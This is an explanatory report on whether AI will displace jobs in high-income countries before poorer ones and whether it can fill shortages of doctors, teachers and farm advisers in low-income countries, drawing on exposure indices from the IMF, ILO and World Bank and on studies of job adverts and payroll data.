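# AI, jobs in rich countries and scarce professional services in poor ones

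## What do the two claims say, and where do they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people normally do by thinking, such as reading a medical scan, answering a customer's question or writing a computer program. The main worry in rich countries is that the many people companies pay to do this kind of work will lose their jobs. In poor countries, a village may have no doctor and a farmer may never have met an agronomist, so the main hope is that AI will give advice that nobody gives now.

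Two claims come from this contrast, and either could be true without the other. The jobs claim is that AI will reduce employment in high-income countries earlier than in poorer ones. The services claim is that AI can provide medical, teaching and farming advice in low-income countries, where too few people are trained or paid to give it. The jobs claim is a forecast about timing, so early job losses in Manila's call centres would count against it. The services claim is about what AI can do for people who otherwise get little or no such advice.

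"High-income" and "low-income" are World Bank categories. The bank, which lends to developing countries, sorts economies by national income per person into four *income groups*: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. Malawi is in the low group, India in the lower-middle, South Africa in the upper-middle and the United States in the high. People who make the two claims are often imprecise about these groups. "Africa" covers several of them, and India, often cited as a country short of doctors, is not a low-income country.

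### The services claim

The best-known advocate of the services claim is Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, a large funder of health, farming and education programmes. He made an early, modest version of the claim in a March 2023 essay reported by Fortune (2023). He noted that a number of developing countries struggle to attract enough doctors, and suggested that AI could take over some of health workers' paperwork, such as insurance claims and notes from a visit. Less paperwork would let health workers see more patients, but someone would still have to employ them.

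By January 2024 he was promising much more. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to the Nigerian business site Nairametrics, he said that Africa had a bigger shortage of teachers and doctors than other places, and promised, "We will provide an AI doctor; we will provide an AI tutor." The AI would give health advice in people's own African languages, and he was already paying for pilot studies. He said new technology usually reaches developing countries about 20 years late, and he wanted AI to arrive at roughly the same time as in the rich world. In a few cases, he said, regulation might even make rich countries slower.

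Gates put the claim most boldly in April 2025, when he said on the podcast *People by WTF* that AI would "provide medical IQ, and there won't be a shortage". He was referring to India and African countries, and both TechSpot and Arab Times' *Tech-proof no more* (2025) reported the remark. Taken literally, it means that software will fully make up for the missing doctors. That is hard to accept, because medical knowledge is only part of what a doctor provides. Patients also need surgery, such as caesarean sections, and clinics stocked with antibiotics.

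In January 2026, Gates added farming to medicine and teaching when he told another Davos audience that his foundation had "three big scenarios" for AI: virtual tutors, virtual doctors and virtual agricultural advisers (Jerving, 2026, *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*). His annual letter, reprinted that month (Pringle, 2026, *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*), contains the most ambitious version of the farming promise: poor farmers will soon get better advice on weather, prices, crop diseases and soil than even the richest farmers get today. He was more careful about medicine, conceding that "we aren't quite there yet" because developers still had to make the systems more reliable and connect them to doctors and nurses who could check and override them.

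The case for the services claim rests on the size of the shortage. Gates gave figures for it in *Expanding access to health care through AI*, where he announced Horizon1000, a programme with the AI company OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them. He wrote that sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers, a gap that even the most aggressive hiring and training could not close in the foreseeable future. Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends about four, and at the current pace the country would need 180 years to catch up. Yet Gates also promised in the announcement that the tools "will support health workers, not replace them".

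That promise fits poorly with the phrase "virtual doctors", which he used in the same month. The services claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, AI stands in for a professional who is absent. In the weak version, AI makes the professionals who are present, or less trained workers such as community health volunteers, better at their jobs. The two versions need different evidence. A study in which nurses make fewer mistakes with an AI assistant supports the weak version but is little evidence about a patient alone with a phone. The Gates Foundation now publicly makes the weak claim. In *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026), it argues that AI works best when it supports people, and gives health workers, teachers and farmers as examples. Farmers fit the weak version less well, because an app that "supports" a farmer is doing the work of an absent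 extension officer (a travelling adviser on crops and livestock).

The foundation has also become more explicit that none of this will happen by itself. If left to the market, AI will serve the richest people in the world, according to the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), published in September. The foundation is committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, but its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. AI advice is also useless to farmers who cannot understand it, and the leading models effectively serve only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*.

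Gates acknowledges that he still has financial ties to the technology industry, though he says any profits will go to the foundation. The foundation also works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. His statements are therefore best read as a funder's aims and predictions, not as evidence that the tools work.

### The jobs claim

The jobs claim grew out of attempts by international bodies to count the jobs that AI could affect, rather than from a single advocate. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published a global estimate in 2023, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, followed in January 2024. Both found that AI could affect a larger share of jobs in richer countries. When the World Bank (2026) launched its *World Development Report 2026* in August 2026, it estimated that AI could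 automate roughly one job in seven in high-income countries, but fewer than one in twenty elsewhere.

The three bodies estimate *exposure*, meaning the share of a job's tasks, or of a country's jobs, that AI could technically perform or change. A payroll clerk who spends the day entering and checking figures has high exposure, while a roofer has low exposure. These estimates are not counts of lost jobs. The clerk may still work for the same employer in ten years, either because the employer never bought the software or because it gave the clerk other work.

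Exposure can turn out well or badly for the worker. *Automation* means that AI does a task in place of a worker, as when software answers the calls a receptionist used to answer. *Augmentation* means that AI helps the worker do the task better or faster, as when the receptionist uses it to write to a patient in a language the receptionist doesn't speak. The distinction matters when comparing countries, because the World Bank's figures show a wide gap between rich and developing countries in the share of jobs at risk of automation, but only a small one in the share that AI could make meaningfully more productive.

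Two more terms describe what has happened rather than what could happen. *Adoption* is the actual use of AI by people, firms or governments. A hospital billing office that does only exposed work has not adopted AI if it still bills on paper. *Displacement* is a fall in employment or hiring that AI causes by taking over tasks. It can happen without dismissals, as when a bank stops recruiting trainees because AI now does their work.

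The fact that rich countries have more exposed jobs does not imply that they will lose jobs first. For that to happen, employers in rich countries must also adopt AI sooner and use it to manage with fewer people rather than to produce more with the same number. Both conditions are plausible, but whether they hold is an empirical question. The World Bank's headline comparison is also limited because it puts all low- and middle-income economies in one group. An average across Malawi and the Philippines could easily hide a country whose office workers are as exposed as those in Europe.

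### Has anyone joined the two?

Gates has come close to making both claims, but he nowhere argues that rich countries will lose jobs before poor ones. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of August 2026, Gates (2026) wrote that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". Fried (2026) reported in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* that Gates expects "far fewer" jobs than today unless governments intervene. He expects AI to hit customer support, software engineering and paralegal work early, among other jobs, and robots to start competing for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. He orders these losses by occupation, although most of his examples are American and he discusses farm advice in low-income countries later in the same essay. The January letter also discusses job disruption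 and AI medicine side by side without ranking countries.

Peter Sands came closer when he shared the Davos stage with Gates in January 2026. He runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for treatment and prevention in poorer countries. Sands described AI screening for tuberculosis in camps in Chad, which has taken in over a million Sudanese refugees. "The question is not replacing any radiologists — there were no radiologists," he said, according to Jerving's report. He thought AI in health care might spread faster in low- and middle-income countries partly because nobody there would object that it had taken their job. That connects jobs with services, but it is an argument about resistance to AI, not a forecast of where unemployment would rise first.

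His example also involves a different technology from the one in the World Bank's job figures. Tuberculosis screening uses *predictive AI*, which outputs a label or a forecast, such as "this X-ray probably shows the disease". The World Bank's estimate of jobs at risk concerns *generative AI*, which produces text, speech or images. Success with screening is a good reason to want more screening, but a much weaker reason to trust a chatbot's answer to a mother who asks whether her child's fever is dangerous.

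The World Bank gives the fullest statement of the two claims together. In the announcement that included its estimate of automation risk, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI had "thrown developing economies a lifeline". He said small, low-cost tools, adapted to local conditions, could bring better medical care, education and farm advice within reach of millions. The Bank qualifies both claims. Its job figures are estimates of risk, with no dates, and the services depend on governments first closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

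The two claims rest on the same capability. In his August essay, Gates lists triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, among the tasks that AI will take over from trained workers. In his Horizon1000 announcement, he says that African health workers have too many patients to triage properly. If software can do triage, it threatens part of a nurse's job in a hospital that pays nurses to do it, and it adds a service in a clinic where nobody has the time. The same applies to whole professions. When interviewers asked Gates which jobs AI would excel in, he almost always named teachers and doctors, according to SlashGear's *You've Been Warned*, and he also wants AI to make up for the lack of teachers and doctors in Africa.

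The important distinction is therefore between work that somebody already does for pay and work that nobody does. It matches the division between rich and poor countries only roughly. The United States could be short of as many as 86,000 doctors by 2036, according to a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges that TechSpot cites, and lower-income countries have plenty of clerks and call-centre staff. Using AI to fill a vacant post can't always be counted as a pure gain either, because a health ministry that buys a virtual doctor may decide that it no longer needs to train a real one.

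### Reading the evidence

Testing the services claim means finding out whether AI advice improves people's health, schooling or harvests. The most convincing method is a *randomised trial*, a study that assigns a tool by chance. Suppose 40 clinics want a diagnostic app and a researcher picks 20 at random to receive it. The two groups should be similar apart from the app, so the researcher can attribute later differences to it if they are larger than chance would explain. If the researcher had instead given the app to the first 20 clinics to volunteer, those might have been the best-run ones, which would probably have done better anyway.

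Studies of learning usually report results in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely scores spread, which lets readers compare results from different tests. If pupils average 50 marks in arithmetic and about two thirds of them score between 40 and 60, the standard deviation is roughly 10 marks. A tutoring program that adds 2 marks then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to ahead of about 58 of them.

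As of December 2026, the strongest models can converse, interpret images and often complete, largely on their own, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes. Because trials are slow and AI improves quickly, many of the published field studies tested models a generation or more older. A poor result may therefore reflect a weakness that developers have since fixed, though a newer model would not solve practical problems such as a clinic's lack of electricity.

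## How is a country's exposure to AI measured?

The claim about jobs depends on estimates of exposure, which vary widely. Recent estimates from international bodies for low-income countries range from 11% to 26% of jobs. Researchers calculate these figures in much the same way, so most of the difference comes from their inputs and the threshold they set for counting a job as exposed.

### From tasks to a national figure

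Researchers begin with a list of the tasks in each occupation and score every task for how well AI could do it, often from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely, with nobody involved). They average the scores within each occupation. Then they multiply each occupation's average by the share of the country's workers who do that job, and add up the results:

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

*E* is the country's exposure, *e*₁ is the average score of the first occupation, *w*₁ is the share of workers in it, and so on through all *n* occupations. An occupation normally gets the same score in every country. For example, a bookkeeper in Malawi gets the same score as one in Canada, so any difference in exposure between the two countries comes from their mix of jobs.

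Norland, a rich country, and Sudara, a poor one, are invented examples with only three occupations each. Office clerks have four tasks: entering data (0.9), drafting letters (0.8), scheduling meetings (0.7) and dealing with visitors (0.4). These scores average 0.7.

| Occupation | Average score | Share of workers in Norland | Share of workers in Sudara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 0.7 | 20% | 4% |
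| Shop assistants | 0.4 | 30% | 16% |
| Manual workers | 0.1 | 50% | 80% |

Norland's exposure is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.17 for Sudara, so Norland is about 1.8 times as exposed.

Headlines usually give the share of workers whose occupation scores above a cutoff, rather than this average. If the cutoff is 0.3, clerks and shop assistants both count, and the shares are 50% in Norland and 20% in Sudara. If it is 0.6, only clerks count, and the shares are 20% and 4%. Raising the cutoff makes Norland look five times as exposed as Sudara instead of two and a half times, although neither country has changed.

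A country's average exposure score can differ widely from its share of highly exposed workers. *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) uses labour surveys from 25 countries and an exposure scale from 0 to 100. The average worker scored 62 in the United States and 37 in low-income countries. Only 12% of workers in low-income countries had high exposure, so reading the score of 37 as "37% of jobs" would overstate that share about threefold.

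### The ILO–NASK index

Most exposure indices take their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The ILO and NASK, a Polish state research institute, instead used Poland's official list of occupations, which has 29,753 tasks in 2,541 occupations, about ten times as many tasks as the international classification of occupations. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes how these tasks were scored.

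The researchers first had three language models rate every task, but the ratings diverged so much that it was hard to tell which model to follow. So they also surveyed 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each respondent rated, from 0 to 100, how far generative AI could automate each of 35 tasks from their own broad type of work. After dropping unusable answers, the researchers had 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Polish and international experts reviewed a sample of these and adjusted scores that looked wrong. The researchers then gave the human scores to an AI model, which predicted scores for the rest of the Polish task list and for the tasks in the international classification.

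The index includes the average of each occupation's task scores and their standard deviation, or spread. The spread matters because jobs with the same average can be very different. If every task in a job scores about 0.5, AI could do about half of each task. If half the tasks score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, an employer could hand the first half to AI but would still need a person for the second.

Gmyrek's team used the two numbers to sort occupations into six groups: not exposed, minimally exposed, and four "gradients" of rising exposure. Gradient 1 jobs have low averages and a wide spread, so AI could take over some tasks while people keep the others. Gradient 4 jobs, many of them clerical, have the highest averages and little spread, which leaves few tasks that clearly need a person. About 3.3% of the world's workers are in Gradient 4. In high-income countries, the share is 9.6% of working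 women and 3.5% of working men.

In later work the ILO treats gradients 3 and 4 as jobs at risk of automation, and gradients 1 and 2 as jobs that AI could augment. Both labels are based on the same score. The augmentation label deserves some suspicion, because the survey asked workers how far AI could automate a task, not how much it could help them with it. A job counts as augmentable because AI could automate only part of it, which doesn't show that the worker would become more productive at the rest.

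### The IMF's adjustment for complementarity

The IMF starts from a different index, which the computer scientist Edward Felten and two colleagues built from O\*NET in 2021. They compared the abilities each occupation requires with what AI applications can do, including image recognition as well as language. Demombynes and colleagues note that dancers scored lowest and genetic counsellors highest.

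Genetic counsellors are probably not the workers AI is most likely to replace. AI may be good at interpreting test results, but counsellors also sit with couples who have just learned that their child may inherit a fatal disease. To allow for this, IMF economists added a score for *complementarity*, meaning how likely AI is to help the people in an occupation rather than replace them. They based it on O\*NET's information about the social, ethical and physical setting of the work and the skill it requires. A judge and a telephone salesperson may both do highly exposed work, but the judge scores higher on complementarity because someone has to be accountable for a prison sentence. The adjusted index therefore reduces the judge's exposure more than the salesperson's.

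When the economists adjusted for complementarity in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, the differences in exposure between the countries shrank. This is probably because rich countries have more lawyers, doctors and managers, whose work is exposed but counted as fairly safe after the adjustment. The IMF's headline percentages don't include this adjustment, so they count all exposed jobs, whether AI is likely to help or replace the people in them.

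### Why the estimates differ

The main published estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What it counts | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | Jobs exposed to AI of any kind | 60% (advanced economies) | 40% (emerging markets), 26% (low-income) |
| IMF, October 2026 | The same | 60% (advanced economies) | 23% (low-income) |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2025 | Jobs exposed to generative AI | 34% (high-income) | 25% (upper-middle), 20% (lower-middle), 11% (low-income) |
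| ILO–World Bank, March 2026 | Jobs exposed to generative AI | about 32% (high-income) | about 15% (low-income) |
| World Bank, August 2026 | Jobs generative AI could automate | 14.2% (high-income) | 4.5% (all others) |
| World Bank, August 2026 | Jobs generative AI could augment | 18.7% (high-income) | 16.2% (all others) |

The IMF reports the highest figures partly because it includes more kinds of AI and partly because it counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the median occupation. Half of all occupations are therefore exposed however capable AI is, and a country's percentage is the share of its workers in that half. The ILO instead tries to set its threshold by what generative AI can do.

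The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, gave the fund's latest numbers at its annual meetings in Bangkok. According to allAfrica (2026), she attributed poor countries' lower exposure to slower adoption of AI. That explanation doesn't fit the method, because the calculation doesn't include adoption.

The estimates of 11% and 15% for low-income countries use the same occupation scores, so they must differ because of the employment data and how the researchers combined the data. For a country with few exposed jobs, these differences alone can change the estimate by more than a third.

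The agreement among the last three rows of the table is not independent confirmation. According to the ILO, the ILO–World Bank paper was a background study for the World Bank's August report. The bank's two figures for high-income countries are essentially the paper's estimate split in two, so they add up to 32.9%, close to the paper's 32%.

### Fewer in a hundred, but more in total

On the World Bank's figures, 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. Low- and middle-income countries still have more jobs at risk in total if they employ more than 3.2 times as many people.

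*Disruption without Dividend?*, an ILO–World Bank paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), lists the share of each income group's employment that its samples cover. If low-income countries have about 8% of the world's workers, those shares imply that high-income countries have about 16%. So of every 1,000 workers in the world, roughly 160 are in high-income countries, and 23 of those have jobs that AI could automate. About 38 of the other 840 do. Some 3.5 billion people are in work, so AI could automate about 80 million jobs in high-income countries and 130 million elsewhere.

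Very few of the 130 million are in the poorest countries. Less than 3% of employment in low-income countries is at risk of automation, which comes to two or three of the 38. Nearly all the rest are in middle-income countries such as India and Brazil. The totals are rough, partly because the paper's sample excludes China, which has the largest workforce of any developing country. But the result would hold even if the totals were off by a fairly large amount.

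A worker picked at random is about three times as likely to have an automatable job in a high-income country as elsewhere. This compares rates rather than totals, so it does not show that automation is mainly a rich-country problem. Of the 1,000 workers, about 30 have augmentable jobs in rich countries and about 136 have them elsewhere, a more uneven split than for automatable jobs.

### Who could actually use AI?

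*Disruption without Dividend?* is also the most serious attempt to correct these figures for conditions in poorer countries. It covers 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's employment. For 50 of them, the researchers had surveys of individual workers. For each of the other 85, they had only coarser tables, so they borrowed detailed scores from a "donor" country matched on job mix, income, population, region and internet use.

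Before any correction, the gap between rich and poor countries comes mainly from automation. In high-income countries, 17% of working women and about 11% of working men have jobs in gradients 3 and 4. Education also matters, because graduates do fairly similar work everywhere but poor countries have far fewer of them. In low-income countries, 32.5% of graduates are in exposed jobs, not far below the 37.7% in high-income countries.

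The first correction is for internet access, since a worker who is offline can't use a chatbot. The researchers could do this for 49 countries with 43% of world employment. For 32 of these, surveys recorded who had access. For the others, the researchers predicted it from such things as a person's age, education and occupation and the country's electricity supply. When they checked the predictions against known cases, 83% were right. They then split exposure into two parts:

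exposed and online = exposure × probability of internet access

exposed and offline = exposure × (1 − probability of internet access)

In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only 10% of the people in those jobs are online, so 1.2% of workers have both an exposed job and internet access. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them have access. Access also differs widely within a single occupation. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. Across the sample, the researchers count 441.8 million augmentable jobs, of which 66.9 million, or 15%, are held by people without internet access. They think the true gap is larger, because good data are scarce for many low-income countries.

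Automatable jobs in poor countries, by contrast, belong mostly to educated office workers, who tend to have internet access already. In low-income countries, 13.2% of graduates have jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of that group are online. Workers whom AI might help, such as shop assistants, are less likely to be online, so Gmyrek and colleagues warn that poorer countries may feel the disruption from AI before they get the benefits. They also worry that these countries could lose office careers before such careers have properly developed.

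The warning is plausible, but it is inferred from who has internet access, and the paper contains no observations of disruption arriving first. The surveys mostly record whether a person or household has access, and some specifically measure use outside work. That is a reasonable guide to whether a shopkeeper could ask a chatbot for help, but a worse guide to displacement, which is the employer's decision. A bank can automate a clerk's job whether or not the clerk has the internet at home, or leave it alone for years because clerks' wages are low. Lack of access is a severe bottleneck in places like Mali and Guinea-Bissau, but 85% of the augmentable jobs in the sample are held by people with access, so the paper's totals don't suggest that it keeps most of the developing world from using AI.

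### Is a clerk the same everywhere?

The second correction is to the assumption that a job consists of the same tasks in every country. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler tested this with two sets of skills surveys. Data for 31 countries came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and data for 15 low- and middle-income countries came from the World Bank. The surveys ask people what they do at work, such as how often they read manuals or spend at least half an hour finding a good solution to a problem.

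From the answers the researchers built measures of computer use (CU), routine manual work (RM), non-routine analytical work (NRA) and non-routine interpersonal work (NRI). They then estimated how each of these relates to an occupation's exposure score across all 46 countries:

exposure = *f*₁(CU) + *f*₂(RM) + *f*₃(NRA) + *f*₄(NRI) + error

Each *f* is a curve fitted to the data. The curves give a predicted exposure for, say, Ghanaian clerks, based on what those clerks report doing. The country's exposure is then the average over occupations, as before.

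People in poorer countries do much less analytical work and more manual work than people with the same job title in rich countries. After the correction, exposure rises more steeply with national income. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. The standard figures therefore probably overstate exposure in poor countries, and the gap between rich and poor countries is wider than the table above shows.

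It is unclear how much wider the gap is. The researchers didn't re-sort occupations into gradients after the correction, so there is no corrected version of the 15% for low-income countries. The data from poorer countries are also weak. They cover only towns and cities and date from 2012 to 2016. On average, 38% of people there skipped the questions about reading, so the researchers estimated most task measures from answers about computer use. The correction therefore largely reflects the fact that people in poorer countries used computers less at work a decade ago.

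The two corrections also have opposite implications for the warning about early disruption. The internet access data suggest that office workers in poor countries have little protection from it. The task surveys suggest that generative AI can do less of their work, since even clerical work there involves more paper handling and other physical chores.

### How reliable are the scores?

This problem is worse for indices built on O\*NET, because the database describes jobs in the United States. Demombynes and colleagues expect American jobs to involve more sophisticated tasks than jobs with the same title in developing countries, so these indices would overstate exposure there. They reduced the error by using narrower occupations, but couldn't remove it. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, the people,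 often in poorer countries, who label and check the material that AI companies train their models on. Poland's list gives the ILO a better starting point, but Poland is also a high-income country, and Gmyrek's team treats the list as an upper limit on how much automation is possible.

A more basic problem is that language models now do much of the scoring. The most widely cited scores date from 2023, when a team led by researchers at OpenAI had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the exercise with three newer models, giving each the same tasks and instructions. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and agreement between models on individual tasks was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern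 University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

Errors of this size can reverse a finding. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on local labour markets, one model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative estimate at county level, while another's gave a positive estimate that was not statistically significant.

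Some scores depend less on which model produces them. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a similar check of an index that rates how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by trial and error. Two other models' scores had correlations of about 0.97 with those of the main model, and the average scores of all three were between 29 and 33 out of 100. The contrast suggests that the wording of the question matters a great deal. "Could this halve the time?" does not specify the software, the worker or the standard of quality, so different models may make different assumptions about them.

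Comparisons between countries depend on which jobs the models disagree about. The models agree fairly well on purely physical work, as Lund and colleagues note in discussing the study by Yin's team, and least on supervisors and on jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Farm labour scores low with every model, and the poorest countries have a great deal of it, so the finding that they are less exposed than rich countries is probably right. The exact percentages are much less certain. In low-income countries, the largest group of exposed workers is in shops and wholesale trade, and drivers are also prominent. These jobs mix physical and mental work, so using a different rater could easily change whether large numbers of people count as exposed.

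## Have job losses come first in high-income countries?

They probably have, although "job losses" is a strong term for what economists have found so far. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers in high-income countries have advertised fewer of the jobs that AI can most easily do, relative to other jobs. In poorer countries, the corresponding fall is small and could be due to chance. Evidence from rich countries points mainly to young people not getting hired rather than to workers being fired, and economists still disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

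### A comparison of 84 countries

The most direct test is *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026) by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu, a background paper for the World Bank's report on AI. It uses 555 million online job adverts from early 2021 to mid-2025 in 84 economies, half of them high-income. The adverts came from Lightcast, a company that gathers them from job boards and employers' websites.

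Hiring can slow for many reasons unrelated to AI, so a before-and-after comparison could overstate AI's effect. The economists instead used *difference-in-differences*. They ranked occupations by how easily AI could replace workers, then compared the change in job adverts between the more and less replaceable halves. They used the less replaceable half to estimate what would have happened without AI.

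Suppose, to invent an example, that employers in one country posted 1,000 adverts a month for bookkeepers before ChatGPT and 800 afterwards. Adverts for electricians fell from 1,000 to 850 over the same period. If bookkeepers had followed the same path as electricians, there would have been 850 adverts for them too. The actual number is about 6% lower, so the estimated effect is 6%, not the 20% that a before-and-after comparison would give. Economists usually do this calculation in logarithms:

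effect = [ln(*R* after) − ln(*R* before)] − [ln(*L* after) − ln(*L* before)]

*R* is the number of adverts for replaceable jobs and *L* is the number for less replaceable ones. In the example, the result is −0.061, which again means about 6% fewer adverts.

The method works only if both kinds of job would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Higher interest rates, for instance, hurt some occupations more than others, so Huang and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to them. They also adjusted for general exposure to generative AI, so the comparison would pick up automation rather than augmentation. They then ran an *event study*, which estimates the gap separately for each period. If the gap was already growing in early 2022, something other than ChatGPT must have started it.

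In high-income countries, adverts for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 5.8% relative to the others, and the gap widened over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

Huang and colleagues also compared countries directly and found larger effects in those with higher incomes. The direct comparison matters because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the groups differ. The insignificant result may hide a small effect, which can easily disappear in noisy data. Among countries with similar incomes, the effects were larger where people used generative AI more, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where the country specialised more in selling digital services abroad.

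One would expect those patterns if AI were responsible. They also imply that a low national income offers only limited protection. A middle-income country with many English-speaking graduates and a large outsourcing industry has several of the features that go with bigger losses, and the World Bank reports falls in job adverts in parts of South Asia and China.

### What a fall in adverts means

Job adverts are only a proxy for employment. An employer can post one advert for ten vacancies, or fill a post without advertising it. Adverts can also fall without any job losses, if fewer bookkeepers quit and employers have fewer to replace. When adverts fall by 5.8%, the effect on employment is probably much smaller at first, because most people in an occupation already have their jobs and aren't looking for new ones.

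Job adverts are a worse proxy in poorer countries, where many people farm, run a stall or find work through relatives. The World Bank accepts that its data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries, and it calls its conclusions tentative. It also groups all these countries together, as it does in its exposure figures. Outsiders would struggle to separate them, because Lightcast sells its data under licence. Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* that they can't release the raw adverts or the combined dataset behind the result.

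Still, the bias may not undermine the main finding, because online adverts in a poor country come disproportionately from formal employers in cities, who hire the office workers most exposed to AI. If adverts for those workers have barely fallen, employment among farmers and stallholders is unlikely to have fallen more.

Freelancers are a more serious omission, because clients on online marketplaces don't post ordinary job adverts. Studies of these marketplaces generally find that generative AI has reduced demand or earnings for easily automated work such as writing and translation, according to the literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Many of the freelancers who do this work live in developing countries.

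### Young workers in the United States

Unlike job adverts, payroll records show who has a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study of these records. It was first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

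The economists divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people who had jobs in the most exposed groups at the start, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, so the shortfall is about 19%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

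The first version of the study reported a fall of 13%, and a later version reported 16%. Both figures came from a stricter test that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so that a company cutting all kinds of jobs would not count as evidence about AI. The 19% figure has no such adjustment, so the difference between 13% and 19% does not show that the effect has grown. Measured the same way as the 19% figure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

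The change of measure is not entirely reassuring. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same economists' summary of the update, reports that the firm-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on technical choices. The simpler measure avoids those choices, but its results are easier to explain by something other than AI.

Other details fit AI better than a general slump. The shortfall comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign that more are leaving their jobs. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified these occupations using data from the AI company Anthropic on what people ask its model Claude to do. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.

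Age may matter because of the kind of knowledge a job needs. A new accountant knows the textbook rules, which a language model has also learned. A senior one knows from experience which clients' figures to distrust, and AI has less written material to learn that from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on written, standardised knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on practice.

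Two other American studies also find that the decline comes from reduced hiring. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link workers to employers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used American CVs and job adverts to reach a similar conclusion about junior staff, according to IE University's *Gen AI and the slowdown in entry level hiring*.

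The Census paper describes the drop in hiring as "immediate", but few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release. Some employers may have frozen recruitment because they expected AI to do the work later, but it is at least as likely that part of the drop had another cause.

The estimates from American job adverts are larger than those for rich countries as a group. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu, examines 285 million US adverts. Adverts for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12% relative to the others, and the effect grew from 6% to 18% over time. The falls were largest for entry-level and office jobs. The data start in 2018, which gives a baseline from before the pandemic. But Liu, Wang and Yu also co-wrote the 84-country study, and both studies use the same method and data supplier, so their agreement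 is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Studies that find little or no effect

A separate team used the same supplier's data and reached a different conclusion. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tests whether US adverts for occupations exposed to AI have fallen disproportionately since late 2022. Hiring has slowed overall, but the article finds little sign of a distinct decline caused by AI.

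The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The New York economists sorted jobs by exposure, while Liu and colleagues compared jobs with similar exposure but whose workers differ in how replaceable they are. If AI reduces demand for some exposed workers and raises it for others, the effects can cancel out in an average across all exposed jobs. The payroll data show this split between jobs where AI automates work and jobs where it helps workers. However, researchers have to judge which workers are replaceable, and a finding that appears with only one way of sorting jobs deserves less confidence than one that appears with several.

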